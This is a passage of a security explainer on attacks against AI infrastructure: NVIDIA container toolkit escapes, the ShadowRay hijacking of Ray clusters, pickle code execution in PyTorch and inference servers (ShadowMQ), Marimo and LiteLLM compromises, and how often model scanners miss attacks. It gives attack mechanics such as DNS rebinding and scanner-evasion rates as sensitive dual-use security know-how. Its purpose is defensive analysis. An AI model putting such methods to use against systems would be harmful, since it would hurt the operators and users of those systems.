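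An administrator could also have missed the importance of toolkit 1.17.8, because NVIDIA described it in the release notes as a bugfix release and didn't mention a security flaw. One listed change added a debugging variable to the hooks. This may well be the fix, since a hook with its own list of variables might no longer inherit variables from the image.

### Why a shared AI cloud is the worst case

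To exploit these flaws, an attacker has to get a malicious image onto a GPU host. In a company that builds all its own images, this means deceiving a developer or tampering with the registry. A managed AI service may run any image that a paying customer uploads, so the attacker can become a customer. Wiz notes that the host doesn't have to be reachable from the internet, because the image itself contains the attack.

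The damage can also spread further on such a service, because an attacker with root on the host can reach every other customer's containers there. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) wouldn't prevent this, since the attacker has taken over the machine that controls the card.

The toolkit is also so common that one flaw affects many providers at once. The Hacker News reported Wiz's estimate that CVE-2025-23266 affected 37% of cloud environments. That figure probably counts environments with a vulnerable version installed, and many of those would never run a container image from an outsider.

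Wiz's tests are better evidence of the danger. The company found that CVE-2024-0132 was exploitable at several cloud providers, and in some cases an attacker could have taken over a Kubernetes cluster shared by several tenants. In separate research, Wiz used similar container escapes to reach sensitive customer data at Replicate, which runs AI models, and at the cloud company DigitalOcean.

### Have attackers used these flaws?

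No known attack has used the toolkit flaws, though the evidence is limited. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that found no exploitation, but it dates from 18 July 2025, the day after Wiz published its working example. By 13 November 2026, OffSeq had found no attack using the 2026 flaw and no public exploit code for it.

Attackers have, however, used flaws in the NVIDIA driver to break out of containers. On 6 December 2026, the South Korean company NHN Cloud disclosed a breach at the National AI Data Center in Gwangju, which it operates. The site serves about 200 institutions and commercial clients, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026). The first attempt came on 29 November. The attacker exploited the driver to break into a container, and malware later turned up on some of the site's hypervisors.

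Some customers' virtual machines on a breached hypervisor had communicated with outside addresses, but by 7 December NHN Cloud had not confirmed any leak of personal data. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) points out that NHN Cloud hasn't named the driver version or the flaw. NVIDIA disclosed five high-severity driver flaws on 30 September, but ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) says it is unknown whether the attacker used any of them. NHN Cloud also disabled the interface of a compromised management tool, so the driver may not have been the attacker's only way in.

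GPU containers depend on both the toolkit and the GPU driver. Updating the toolkit does not fix flaws in the driver, so an operator has to follow security notices for each.

### Patching and disabling the hook

Patching the toolkit shouldn't slow the GPU, because the toolkit runs while a container starts, not during the calculations that follow. But upgrading can interrupt jobs and cause compatibility problems. Before version 26.7.0, even an Operator upgrade that changed only descriptive labels could stop the GPU jobs on a machine, which is a reason to delay an upgrade during a long training run. Administrators who couldn't upgrade the whole package in 2025 could install toolkit 1.17.8 with an older Operator.

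Toolkit 1.17.7 caused failures in some configurations, including one common on Slurm clusters, and NVIDIA advised affected users to stay on 1.17.6 until the next release. Both versions contain CVE-2025-23266, a critical flaw fixed in 1.17.8, so users who followed that advice but never upgraded are still vulnerable.

Linux distributors that package the toolkit themselves add further delay. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), the fix reached Amazon Linux on 20 July 2026, 19 days after disclosure. Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260216175* (2026) describes a SUSE update for CVE-2024-0132 from February 2026, almost 17 months after NVIDIA's first fix. Customers of a managed service can't install these updates and have to ask the provider which version it runs.

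For CVE-2025-23266, an administrator who couldn't update could turn off the enable-cuda-compat hook instead. This shouldn't affect speed either, but images that need a newer CUDA version than the host's driver supports may stop working. It presumably doesn't help toolkits older than 1.17.5, which are vulnerable in CDI mode but don't have that hook. It also protects against only this flaw, and the next one was in a different part of the toolkit.

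Kubernetes has a more general protection, user namespaces, which make root inside a container an ordinary user on the host. GPU containers managed by the Operator can't use it. NVIDIA tells users to leave it off, explaining in the notes for version 26.3.1 that the toolkit's hook would otherwise run as that ordinary user and couldn't read the configuration file it needs, so the container wouldn't start.

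### Sandboxes, virtual machines and dedicated hosts

A sandboxed runtime such as Google's gVisor puts a layer of software between a container and the host's kernel, so the container can't send requests to the kernel directly. This slows some operations, though it shouldn't much affect long calculations on the GPU. gVisor supports the NVIDIA toolkit, and Wiz confirmed that CVE-2024-0132 also worked under gVisor. It probably worked because the toolkit prepares the container from the host, outside the sandbox. On some versions of Linux, the last step of Wiz's attack, through Docker's socket, didn't work without changes, so gVisor made the attack harder but didn't prevent it.

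Wiz recommends at least one barrier stronger than a container, such as a virtual machine. Kata Containers, for example, runs each Kubernetes pod in its own virtual machine. If the toolkit also runs inside that virtual machine, an attacker who exploits it gains root access only there.

Virtual machines usually get a GPU through passthrough, which assigns a whole card to one machine. The machine's driver then controls the card almost directly, so calculations should run at close to normal speed. Virtual machines use more memory than plain containers and take longer to start. The bigger drawback is that a customer who needs a seventh of a GPU occupies all of it. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software can divide a card among virtual machines, but NVIDIA's Operator has supported this on the A30, A100 and H100 only with a paid subscription.

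GPU virtual machines also have compatibility limits. When NVIDIA added support for its RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell server card in virtual machines on Kubernetes, passthrough worked only with Ubuntu 22.04. Operator 26.7.0 can run GPU containers and GPU virtual machines on the same host, but Kubernetes may assign the same card to both, and the second job then fails. NVIDIA advises submitting such jobs one at a time or using separate hosts for containers and virtual machines.

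Virtual machines have flaws too. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a Linux flaw, disclosed in October 2026, that let a virtual machine read the host's memory in live sandboxes run by the web hosting company Vercel. Researchers also used the flaw to run code on the host, but only in a laboratory. An attacker exploiting a toolkit flaw would need a second flaw like this to get from one customer's virtual machine to another's.

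The alternative is to give each customer whole servers. Containers then run at full speed with no extra compatibility problems, and an attacker who becomes root finds only their own data on the machine. Small jobs waste capacity, because other customers can't use the idle GPUs. The provider also has to erase each server thoroughly before the next customer gets it, and limit what a server's credentials can do elsewhere in the cluster.

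A virtual machine or dedicated server for each customer seems worth the cost for a provider that runs strangers' images, because the toolkit has had a serious flaw in each of the last three years. A team that runs its own machines can reasonably rely on prompt patching if it also controls where its images come from. Trend Micro recommends scanning images and blocking unsafe ones before they run, and Wiz advises prioritising patches for the hosts most likely to run public or untrusted images.

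## Clusters that run anyone's jobs: the attacks on Ray

From 2023 onwards, attackers took over Ray clusters by sending them jobs over the internet. The clusters ran the jobs without checking who had sent them, so the attackers did not need to break out of a container, which is what the flaws in NVIDIA's toolkit allow. Oligo Security, which found the attacks, named the first campaign ShadowRay and called it the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through flaws in modern AI infrastructure.

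### What Ray does with a job

Ray is open-source software that spreads a Python program over a cluster of machines. The company Anyscale maintains it. A programmer marks the parts of the program that can run separately, and Ray sends each part to a machine with a free processor or GPU. AI teams use Ray to train, tune and serve models that are too large for one machine. Anyscale says the organisations that run it include Uber, Amazon and OpenAI.

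One machine, the head node, keeps track of the others. It also hosts a web dashboard and the Jobs API, an interface that people and programs use to submit work. A job can be any command the machine's operating system can run, including commands unrelated to Python or AI.

Ray's documentation page *Security* warns that anybody who can reach the dashboard, the Jobs API or the Ray Client service can run any code on the cluster. Ray doesn't distinguish between "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection" (a rootkit is malware that hides itself, and an S3 bucket is storage on Amazon's cloud). Ray also passes Python objects between machines in a format that can carry code, a danger it shares with several inference servers.

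Ray could hardly filter out harmful jobs, because a training script is arbitrary code and nobody can list in advance what a legitimate one may do. The remaining defence is to control who can submit jobs, and open-source Ray had no built-in way to do that until November 2025.

### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In late 2023, the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them by version 2.8.1. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was the missing check on the Jobs API. It has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but Anyscale disputed that it was a vulnerability.

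Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) called the reported issues bugs rather than vulnerabilities because Ray is designed to run the code submitted to it. Ray's documentation told users to keep Ray inside a controlled network and enforce security outside the cluster. Anyscale acknowledged that Ray lacked authentication and said it would eventually add this, but that doing so was complicated and could break existing programs.

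This position is reasonable, since plenty of internal software relies on its network for security, and a password on the dashboard doesn't help much if the rest of the cluster's traffic is open. Users who followed the instructions were safe from strangers on the internet.

The case for calling it a flaw rests on how people used Ray. Oligo found that many ready-made templates for installing Ray in the cloud set the dashboard to accept connections from every network, and that Ray's own Kubernetes guide encouraged the same setting. Industry experts whom Oligo consulted hadn't heard of the Jobs API, let alone the CVE. Most Ray users are AI specialists, and one mistake in a firewall rule gave strangers full control because nothing else blocked them.

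Anyscale and the researchers agreed on how Ray behaved but disagreed about who had to prevent the harm. The researchers seem to have the stronger argument. Anyscale's hosted version of Ray already had authentication, so the company evidently thought it was worth having where it was responsible for the outcome. It has since added authentication to the open-source version too.

### How the "disputed" label hid the flaw

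The CVE programme tags a contested entry as DISPUTED without deciding who is right. Many security teams rely on scanners that compare their installed software with vulnerability databases, rather than reading CVE records themselves. Oligo reports that many scanners ignored disputed entries. When Oligo checked in early 2024, Google's Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) database didn't contain the flaw. A company could therefore scan an exposed Ray cluster and get a clean result.

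The databases caught up slowly. Red Hat opened its entry, *Ray Job Submission Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025), in August 2025, and GitHub didn't review its entry until 30 September 2025, nearly two years after publication. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023) lists 2.49.2, the newest version at the time of the review, as the last affected version, but the next few releases had no authentication either. A scanner that relies on that list would presumably report version 2.50 as safe.

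Even a perfect scanner would have had trouble with this flaw, because no version fixed it. The danger to a cluster depended on its network settings, which a list of installed software doesn't show.

### ShadowRay, September 2023 to March 2024

Oligo published its findings in March 2024. The oldest trace of an attack, in the job history of a compromised cluster, dates from 5 September 2023, almost three months before the CVE became public. The attack used a reverse shell, a connection that the victim's machine opens to the attacker, who can then run commands on that machine.

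The same job history showed that attackers had copied files of password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack. Oligo also found a great many other secrets within the attackers' reach on the compromised machines:

- passwords for production databases
- SSH keys, which open connections to other machines
- access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe
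- access to cloud accounts and, on some clusters, to Kubernetes with administrator rights.

Some of these could do more damage than the loss of the cluster. With a Hugging Face token, for instance, an attacker could replace a company's published model with a doctored one and reach everyone who downloads it. Oligo doesn't report that anyone did this. Attackers on a cluster that was training or serving a model could also have stolen the model or altered its answers to users.

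The attackers demonstrably mined cryptocurrency, which involves long calculations that GPU clusters handle well. The most expensive GPU machine on Amazon's cloud cost $858,480 a year at the time, or about $98 an hour, and several of the GPU models in the compromised clusters were out of stock. Mining at those prices would probably lose money, but the attackers paid for neither the machines nor the electricity. One attacker ranked 148th of 3,216 miners in a shared mining pool.

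Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power at risk were worth almost a billion dollars. This is a rough value for the hardware that attackers might have controlled, not an estimate of what they earned or what the victims lost.

### ShadowRay 2.0, November 2025

The attackers in the second campaign were different but got in the same way. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a group calling itself IronErn440, which may have been active since September 2024. They call the result a self-propagating botnet, a network of hijacked machines that spreads to more machines by itself.

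The attackers automated the search for new clusters. They sent a small test job to addresses across the internet, designed to make any machine that ran it contact a server they were watching. When a machine made contact, the attackers knew they could reach it and run their code on it, so they sent it a real job.

Once inside a cluster, the attackers used Ray itself to spread their malware. Ray's scheduler lets a program list all the machines and choose which one runs a task, which is useful when data is already on a particular machine. The attackers' job listed every working machine and sent the malware to each. Intruders usually need another flaw or a stolen password to move between machines, and defenders watch for that, but this traffic looked like ordinary Ray work.

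Every 15 minutes, infected machines fetched the latest version of the malware from GitLab, a code-hosting site, so a change could reach every victim within hours. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, and by 10 November they had started again on GitHub. When that repository came down on 17 November, they opened another the same day.

The malware was designed to stay hidden. It checked each cluster's processors and GPUs and requested about 60% of them, so that the owner's work would slow down without stopping. It also gave its processes the names of ordinary system services. On one cluster, the miner used 23.9 GB of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as 0% busy, because the miner ran as a separate process that the dashboard didn't count. The attackers particularly wanted clusters with NVIDIA A100s, which rent for $3 to $4 an hour each.

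Several groups were after the same clusters. IronErn440's scripts killed rival miners and blocked the servers those miners reported to. The scripts also looked for any process using more than 25% of the processor, as many training jobs do. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that the groups often killed legitimate work.

Lumelsky and Elbaz also think a language model wrote much of the malware. They point to its tidy explanatory comments, pointless status messages and one remark that reads like a reply to an instruction. That is fair evidence that the attackers used one, but nothing in the attack needed AI. The attackers probably got more help from Ray's job logs, which showed exactly why an attempt had failed.

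### 230,000 exposed servers, and how many victims?

Lumelsky and Elbaz report that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet in November 2025. This figure includes any machine that an internet scan could find, and they say only a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised. Some were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers.

The growth is also uncertain. In one place the researchers put the earlier number at a few thousand, but their chart caption gives a tenfold increase, which would make the earlier number about 20,000.

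Estimates for the first campaign also vary. Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers in its headline and hundreds of compromised clusters in its text. Both can be true, since a cluster contains many machines. But in *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted only 315 affected hosts on 28 March 2024. Part of the gap may come from clusters that expose one address to the internet and keep their other machines behind it. "Hundreds of clusters" is the safest figure for the first campaign.

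### Authentication arrives, switched off

After the first ShadowRay report, Anyscale released a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the outside. Ray did not offer authentication until version 2.52.0, released on 21 November 2025, three days after the report on ShadowRay 2.0.

Ray's token authentication requires every machine in the cluster and every user to hold a long secret, called a token, and Ray refuses requests that don't include it. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, wrote for Anyscale that the feature would ship as an opt-out, which normally means that it is on unless someone turns it off. But it shipped off by default. Within a week, Ray received another CVE, CVE-2025-34351, for the insecure default alone, with a score of 9.3.

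Anyscale has been turning authentication on by default in stages. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59, from October 2026, turns it on when a script starts a new cluster on the user's own machine. When an administrator starts a head node by hand, the cluster uses authentication if a token already exists on that machine. Otherwise it starts without authentication and logs a warning. Version 2.61 will extend the default to all clusters, and a head node without a token will not start unless the administrator has explicitly disabled authentication. On 29 November 2026, the current version on PyPI, the main site for downloading Python packages, was still 2.60.1.

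Three years after the CVE, a cluster of several machines could still start without authentication by default. Many users are also well behind the latest release. pepy.tech's *ray*, which tracks downloads, lists 2.56.1 and 2.55.1 as the most downloaded versions in the quarter to October 2026. Automated testing inflates these counts, but both versions leave authentication off by default.

The token never expires, Ray stores it in plain text, and anyone listening on an unencrypted connection can copy it. Whoever holds it can do everything on the cluster, because Ray has no separate permissions for different developers and doesn't try to isolate jobs from one another.

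### CVE-2025-62593: reaching Ray through a browser

Version 2.52.0 also fixed a flaw that undermines the argument about controlled networks. Developers often run Ray on their own laptops, where it accepts connections only from the same machine. This blocks direct connections from the internet but allows them from the developer's web browser, which runs code from the sites the developer visits. A malicious site could therefore reach Ray through the browser.

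Ray's developers knew this and made Ray reject job submissions from browsers. Ray recognised browsers by the User-Agent, a line that identifies the program sending a request and begins with "Mozilla" in all common browsers. But web standards allow a page's code to change that line, and Firefox and Safari follow the standard. Chrome users were protected only because a bug in Chrome prevents the change.

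Browsers have a second safeguard, which restricts how a page from one site can communicate with another. The attack got around this with DNS rebinding. The attacker's site first gives the browser its real address, then gives the address of the developer's own machine when the browser looks up the same name again. The browser still treats that address as the attacker's site and lets the page send requests to Ray. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), a copy of Ray's own advisory, scores the flaw 9.4 and warns that a malicious advertisement would be enough to carry out the attack. The page could also reach Ray clusters elsewhere on a company's private network through the developer's browser.

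Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates the flaw as important rather than critical, because the victim has to visit a malicious page and the rebinding has to work. On 17 August 2026, nearly nine months after the fix, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA gave federal civilian agencies until 20 August to act, which The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* describes as one of the tightest deadlines the agency sets.

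Writing for Anyscale, Saglam (2026) confirmed in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that the listing was accurate, and OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) links to the catalogue entry. Anyscale's post doesn't identify the attackers or say how many developers they reached. The listing therefore shows that attacks happened, but not that they were common.

The first fix was incomplete. Version 2.52.1 checked for more signs of a browser, but through version 2.53.0 the check still ignored delete requests, so a web page could remove jobs or shut down a running model. Version 2.54.0 fixed that in February 2026. A token would have blocked all of these attacks, because a web page cannot read or guess it. Anyscale now recommends tokens for development machines as well as for production.

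### How Kubernetes and Slurm decide whom to trust

All job schedulers run other people's code, so Ray isn't unusual in that. The difference is in what they check first.

| Scheduler | Who can submit a job | Whose rights the job gets | What separates jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray without a token | Anyone who can reach its ports | Those of Ray itself | Nothing within one cluster |
| Ray with a token | Anyone with the cluster's token | Those of Ray itself | Nothing within one cluster |
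| Kubernetes | Users and programs with the right permission | Those set for the job, within the cluster's rules | Containers and, if configured, network rules |
| Slurm | Users with an account on the cluster | Those of the user's own account | Ordinary Linux permissions |

Slurm comes from scientific computing, where hundreds of researchers may share one cluster and each has a named account. When a researcher submits a script, Slurm runs it under that researcher's account on every machine the script uses, so it can't open a colleague's private files. Slurm usually relies on a service called MUNGE, which attaches the user's identity to each request and protects it with a secret key. But all the machines in the cluster share that key, so an attacker who becomes root on one of them can pose as any user.

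Kubernetes relies less on trusting its users. Its central server identifies who is making each request and checks whether they have permission for that action, so one user may be allowed to start jobs while another can only view them. These checks protect tenants only if the administrator sets permissions narrowly, and they don't restrict network traffic between pods, which is allowed by default.

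That default matters because many organisations run Ray inside Kubernetes. Kubernetes checks who may create a Ray cluster, but the cluster has its own Jobs API, and jobs sent there bypass Kubernetes' checks. A program in another tenant's pod might be able to submit one. Newer versions let administrators close this gap. KubeRay, which manages Ray on Kubernetes, can generate a random token for each cluster, and Ray can also be set to check with Kubernetes whether a user has permission to use the cluster.

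### What would have stopped each attack

The main defence against both ShadowRay campaigns is to keep Ray's ports off the internet. Bishop Fox recommended this in 2023, along with a proxy that requires a login for outside access to the dashboard. Either measure would have blocked the first job, and so everything after it. Updating Ray would not have helped in the first campaign and would have helped very little in the second, because even version 2.52.0 helps only if someone turns on token authentication. An organisation that doesn't trust every team to configure this correctly can enforce it centrally, as Red Hat does in version 3.0 of its OpenShift AI platform.

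Other measures would have limited the damage. A cluster that can connect only to an approved list of outside addresses can't reach a mining pool. Blocking known bad addresses would have worked less well, because the malware came from GitLab and GitHub, which many companies use, and the mining traffic looked like ordinary encrypted web browsing. If Ray doesn't run as root and holds only the passwords its current jobs need, an intruder gets fewer privileges and passwords. Operators should also measure GPU use with the driver's own tools, since the miner didn't show up in Ray's dashboard.

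Upgrading to Ray 2.52.0 stops the browser attack, as does requiring a token on any version that supports one. A firewall at the edge of the network doesn't stop it, because the harmful request comes from the developer's own machine. Saglam points out that every machine and service inside the trusted boundary is in effect authorised to submit work, and advises drawing that boundary as tightly as possible. Even a tight boundary doesn't protect the users inside it from each other, so teams that need to keep their work apart should have separate clusters.

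## Model files and messages that run code: PyTorch and ShadowMQ

An exposed Ray cluster will run an attacker's code because Ray is designed to run the programs people send it. Less obviously, opening a model file or reading a message from another program can also run an attacker's code, because a lot of AI software stores and sends data in pickle, a Python format that can run code as soon as a program loads it. In 2025, researchers disclosed that a PyTorch loading mode documented as safe could still run code hidden in a model file. Other researchers found that several popular servers for running language models would load pickled messages from anyone who could connect to them.

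### Why loading a pickle file can call a function

A Python program keeps its data in objects, such as a list of settings or a model with millions of weights. Pickle turns an object into bytes that a program can store or send, and later turns the bytes back into an object. Some objects need special steps to rebuild, so pickle lets a programmer name a function that does the rebuilding. Any function will do, as this harmless class shows:

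```python
class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("Hello",))
```

When a program saves a `Greeting` object, pickle writes the name of the function `print` and the word "Hello" to the file. When somebody loads the file, Python looks up `print` and calls it with "Hello", which then appears on the screen. The call runs even though that person only meant to read data, and their computer doesn't need a copy of the `Greeting` class.

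*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a pickle file as a small program, a series of instructions that Python carries out in order. An attacker could use those instructions to name a powerful function, such as one that runs system commands. The code runs during loading, so checking the model afterwards is too late. Security researchers have warned about this since 2011.

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains only the weights and the name, type and shape of each block of numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. But the file can't describe the model's structure, so the program that loads it must already have the code for that.

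Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined more than 16,000 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Repositories that offered only pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month. Developers of large language models now mostly publish in safetensors, but people who fine-tune those models often add a pickle file of training settings when they share their versions.

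### CVE-2025-32434: the safe mode that wasn't

PyTorch added a restricted way to load pickle files in November 2022. A programmer turns it on with the setting `weights_only=True`. The file can then call only a short list of approved functions needed to rebuild weights. If the file refers to anything else, loading stops with an error. PyTorch's documentation described this mode as safe.

The researcher Ji'an Zhou found that a model file could still run commands in this mode. According to PyTorch's advisory, which OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) reproduces, the flaw affects version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixes it. The advisory came out on 18 April 2025, after 2.6.0, so anyone who kept PyTorch up to date was already protected.

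The advisory doesn't explain what the fix changed. In weights-only mode, version 2.6.0 rejects files in PyTorch's obsolete tar-based format, so the vulnerability was probably in how older versions handled those files.

OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3, which assumes that an attack requires no action by a user. That is accurate for a service that automatically loads the models its customers upload, but someone attacking a researcher has to persuade them to load the file. The flaw was most harmful to careful users who had turned on the restricted mode. Before version 2.6, that mode was off by default, and anyone who hadn't turned it on was already exposed to ordinary malicious pickle files.

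Version 2.6 also made the restricted mode the default, but that mode blocks some models from loading. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% contained at least one such model. Some library developers, including those of the language-processing library Flair, turn the mode off in their own code. A person who loads a Flair model therefore doesn't get the protection, even with the latest PyTorch, and may not know it.

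### ShadowMQ: one mistake copied between servers

An inference server is a program that runs a trained model to answer users' requests. A large model may need several GPUs, so the server often splits the work among processes that send each other messages, sometimes between machines. Many inference servers use a library called ZeroMQ to send these messages.

ZeroMQ's Python version has a function, `recv_pyobj()`, that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. A programmer who uses it may never see the word "pickle". The function is reasonably safe between processes that trust each other, but Oligo Security found servers that used it on network connections with no authentication. Anyone who could reach such a connection could run code on the server without using a model file.

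Oligo first noticed the pattern in 2024 in Meta's Llama Stack, a toolkit for building applications on Meta's language models. It then found nearly identical code in other companies' servers, because developers had copied files between projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both projects. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ and published its findings in November 2025.

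| Project | CVE | Fixed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | JSON replaced pickle |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | A new engine without the flaw became the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | The server checks a secret-based code on each message |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | msgpack replaced pickle |
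| SGLang | None | Not fully, as of November 2025 | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | Not as of November 2025 | Nothing |

Some of these fixes are stronger than others. Meta and Modular removed the cause, because JSON and msgpack carry only data. NVIDIA's server rejects any message without a valid HMAC, a short code that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. If the server still unpickles the messages it accepts, an attacker who steals the key could presumably run code there. Switching vLLM back to its old engine would presumably bring the flaw back too.

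Copied code is also harder to track than a shared library. When many programs use the same library, its developers can fix a flaw once, and a scanner can list every program that has the old version. Copied code has no such link to the original, so Meta's fix in October 2024 did not reach the other servers. A scanner that relies on CVE numbers would not have found the flaw in SGLang or Sarathi-Serve, because it had no CVE number in either project. Few companies are likely to depend on Sarathi-Serve, which is a research project. The flaw matters more in SGLang, whose developers list xAI, LinkedIn and several large cloud providers among its users.

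Oligo demonstrated the attack on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but didn't report any real attacks. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet by searching for the greeting that all ZeroMQ software sends. Many other kinds of program use the library, so this isn't a count of vulnerable AI servers. Oligo says only that some of the connections clearly belonged to working inference servers.

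The Hacker News (2025) lists two severity scores for Meta's version of the flaw, 6.3 and 9.3, so the scores don't establish how dangerous it is. An administrator can learn more by checking whether the server's internal ports accept connections from other machines. If they do, allowing connections only from the machines that need them blocks outsiders even before a patch is available.

### Why attackers want notebooks and development machines

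A researcher's machine usually holds credentials for the data, the models and the cluster, and its users run strangers' packages and models on it every day. Attackers can also get in through dataset files, as the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed. A security tool can't simply treat new code as suspicious, because the machine is there to run new code.

Notebook servers are also a risk because a stranger can run code with the researcher's access if the login check fails. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) points out that research teams often set up notebooks outside the normal security review and give them broad cloud credentials.

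Sysdig's example is Marimo, an open-source alternative to the Jupyter notebook. On 8 April 2026, Marimo's developers disclosed that the notebook's built-in terminal accepted connections without a login (CVE-2026-39987). They had included a login check for other connections of this type but left it out for the terminal.

Sysdig set up honeypots running the vulnerable software. The first attack came 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory, although nobody had published exploit code. The attacker confirmed that commands worked, then returned twice. On the second return, the attacker took a file of fake cloud credentials in a session that lasted less than three minutes.

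Only one attacker broke in during the first 12 hours, while another 125 addresses probed the servers. Sysdig suggests that attackers are using AI to turn advisories into working attacks, but its evidence is mostly the speed of the attack, and it describes this attacker's exploration as manual. The advisory named the unprotected connection, so a person could easily have done all of this in under ten hours without AI. GCVE's *CVE-2026-39987* (2026) records that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 April.

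Marimo 0.23.0 fixes the flaw. Sysdig lists versions up to 0.20.4 as affected. The status of the versions in between is unclear, so it is safest to treat everything before 0.23.0 as vulnerable. The flaw had no CVE number when the attacks began, so organisations that wait for one would have missed the warning.

### LiteLLM: two compromises in one year

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs use many companies' language models through a single interface, so the machines running it often hold keys to several of them. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026.

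In March, two malicious versions of LiteLLM were on PyPI for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they searched for SSH keys, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and credentials for the three largest cloud providers. LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its own software. People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because the image specified exact package versions and so never downloaded the malicious ones.

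The second compromise, in October, began with a configuration file that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that LiteLLM removed the file months before the compromise but never revoked the key. An attacker used the key to obtain a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories on GitHub.

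The attacker released a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, on 21 October. It was on PyPI for about two hours, and Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims is probably lower, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. The malware ran every time Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM.

About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such credentials to run AI services at the victim's expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

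Less than a month later, Socket's *Microsoft’s agent-framework PyPI package Compromised with Credential Stealer* (2026) described a similar attack on a Microsoft package for building AI agents. Versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 stole credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically. This malware also ran when Python started. Neither attack depended on pickle, so both could have affected teams that used only safetensors.

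### How much do scanners catch?

Model scanners check pickle files for dangerous content, usually by comparing the functions a file calls with a list of forbidden ones. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded models. A complete list is hard to write because Python has an enormous number of functions, and many that look harmless can run code indirectly.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, found 133 such functions, 89% of which got past the best scanner tested. They also found 22 different ways in which five common AI libraries could load pickle data, and the scanners missed 19 of them completely. Libraries have so many loading paths partly because they support old and compressed formats, and an old format apparently caused PyTorch's flaw too.

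Two studies measured how many malicious files each tool missed and how many harmless ones it rejected. Kellas and colleagues used 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) used 3,000 harmless models and 3,000 into which they had inserted new attacks of their own, so their test was deliberately hard.

| Tool | Malicious missed (Kellas and colleagues) | Harmless rejected (Kellas and colleagues) | Malicious missed (Pradhan and colleagues) | Harmless rejected (Pradhan and colleagues) |
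|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 0% |
| ModelScan | 10.7% | 6.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Fickling | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 94.5% |
| ModelTracer | 47.6% | 0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | 0% | 37.7% | 32.0% | 1.8% |
| PickleBall | 0% | 20.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84 of the 85 malicious models in an existing collection, but performed very poorly in the newer test. They are good at finding attacks that resemble known ones, which include much of what criminals upload, but poor at finding new ones. Fickling caught every malicious model but also flagged nearly every harmless one, and users would soon ignore such frequent warnings.

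ModelTracer instead loads the model and monitors its behaviour. Its results vary so much because it checks for only a few kinds of activity, such as starting a program or opening a network connection. It missed malicious models that only read or changed files.

The 32% figure understates the weights-only mode's performance, because all 961 files it missed relied on an altered copy of a standard Python module. An attacker would presumably have to get that copy onto the victim's machine first, and someone who can replace parts of Python there can usually run code already.

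Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to reject fewer harmless models. It analyses the source code of the library that produced a model, works out which functions a genuine model from that library needs, and blocks all others. It loaded 79.8% of the harmless models, compared with 62.3% for the weights-only mode, and made loading about 2.6% slower on average. PickleBall can't rule out an attack built entirely from permitted functions, though the researchers knew of no real example.

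### What a signature proves

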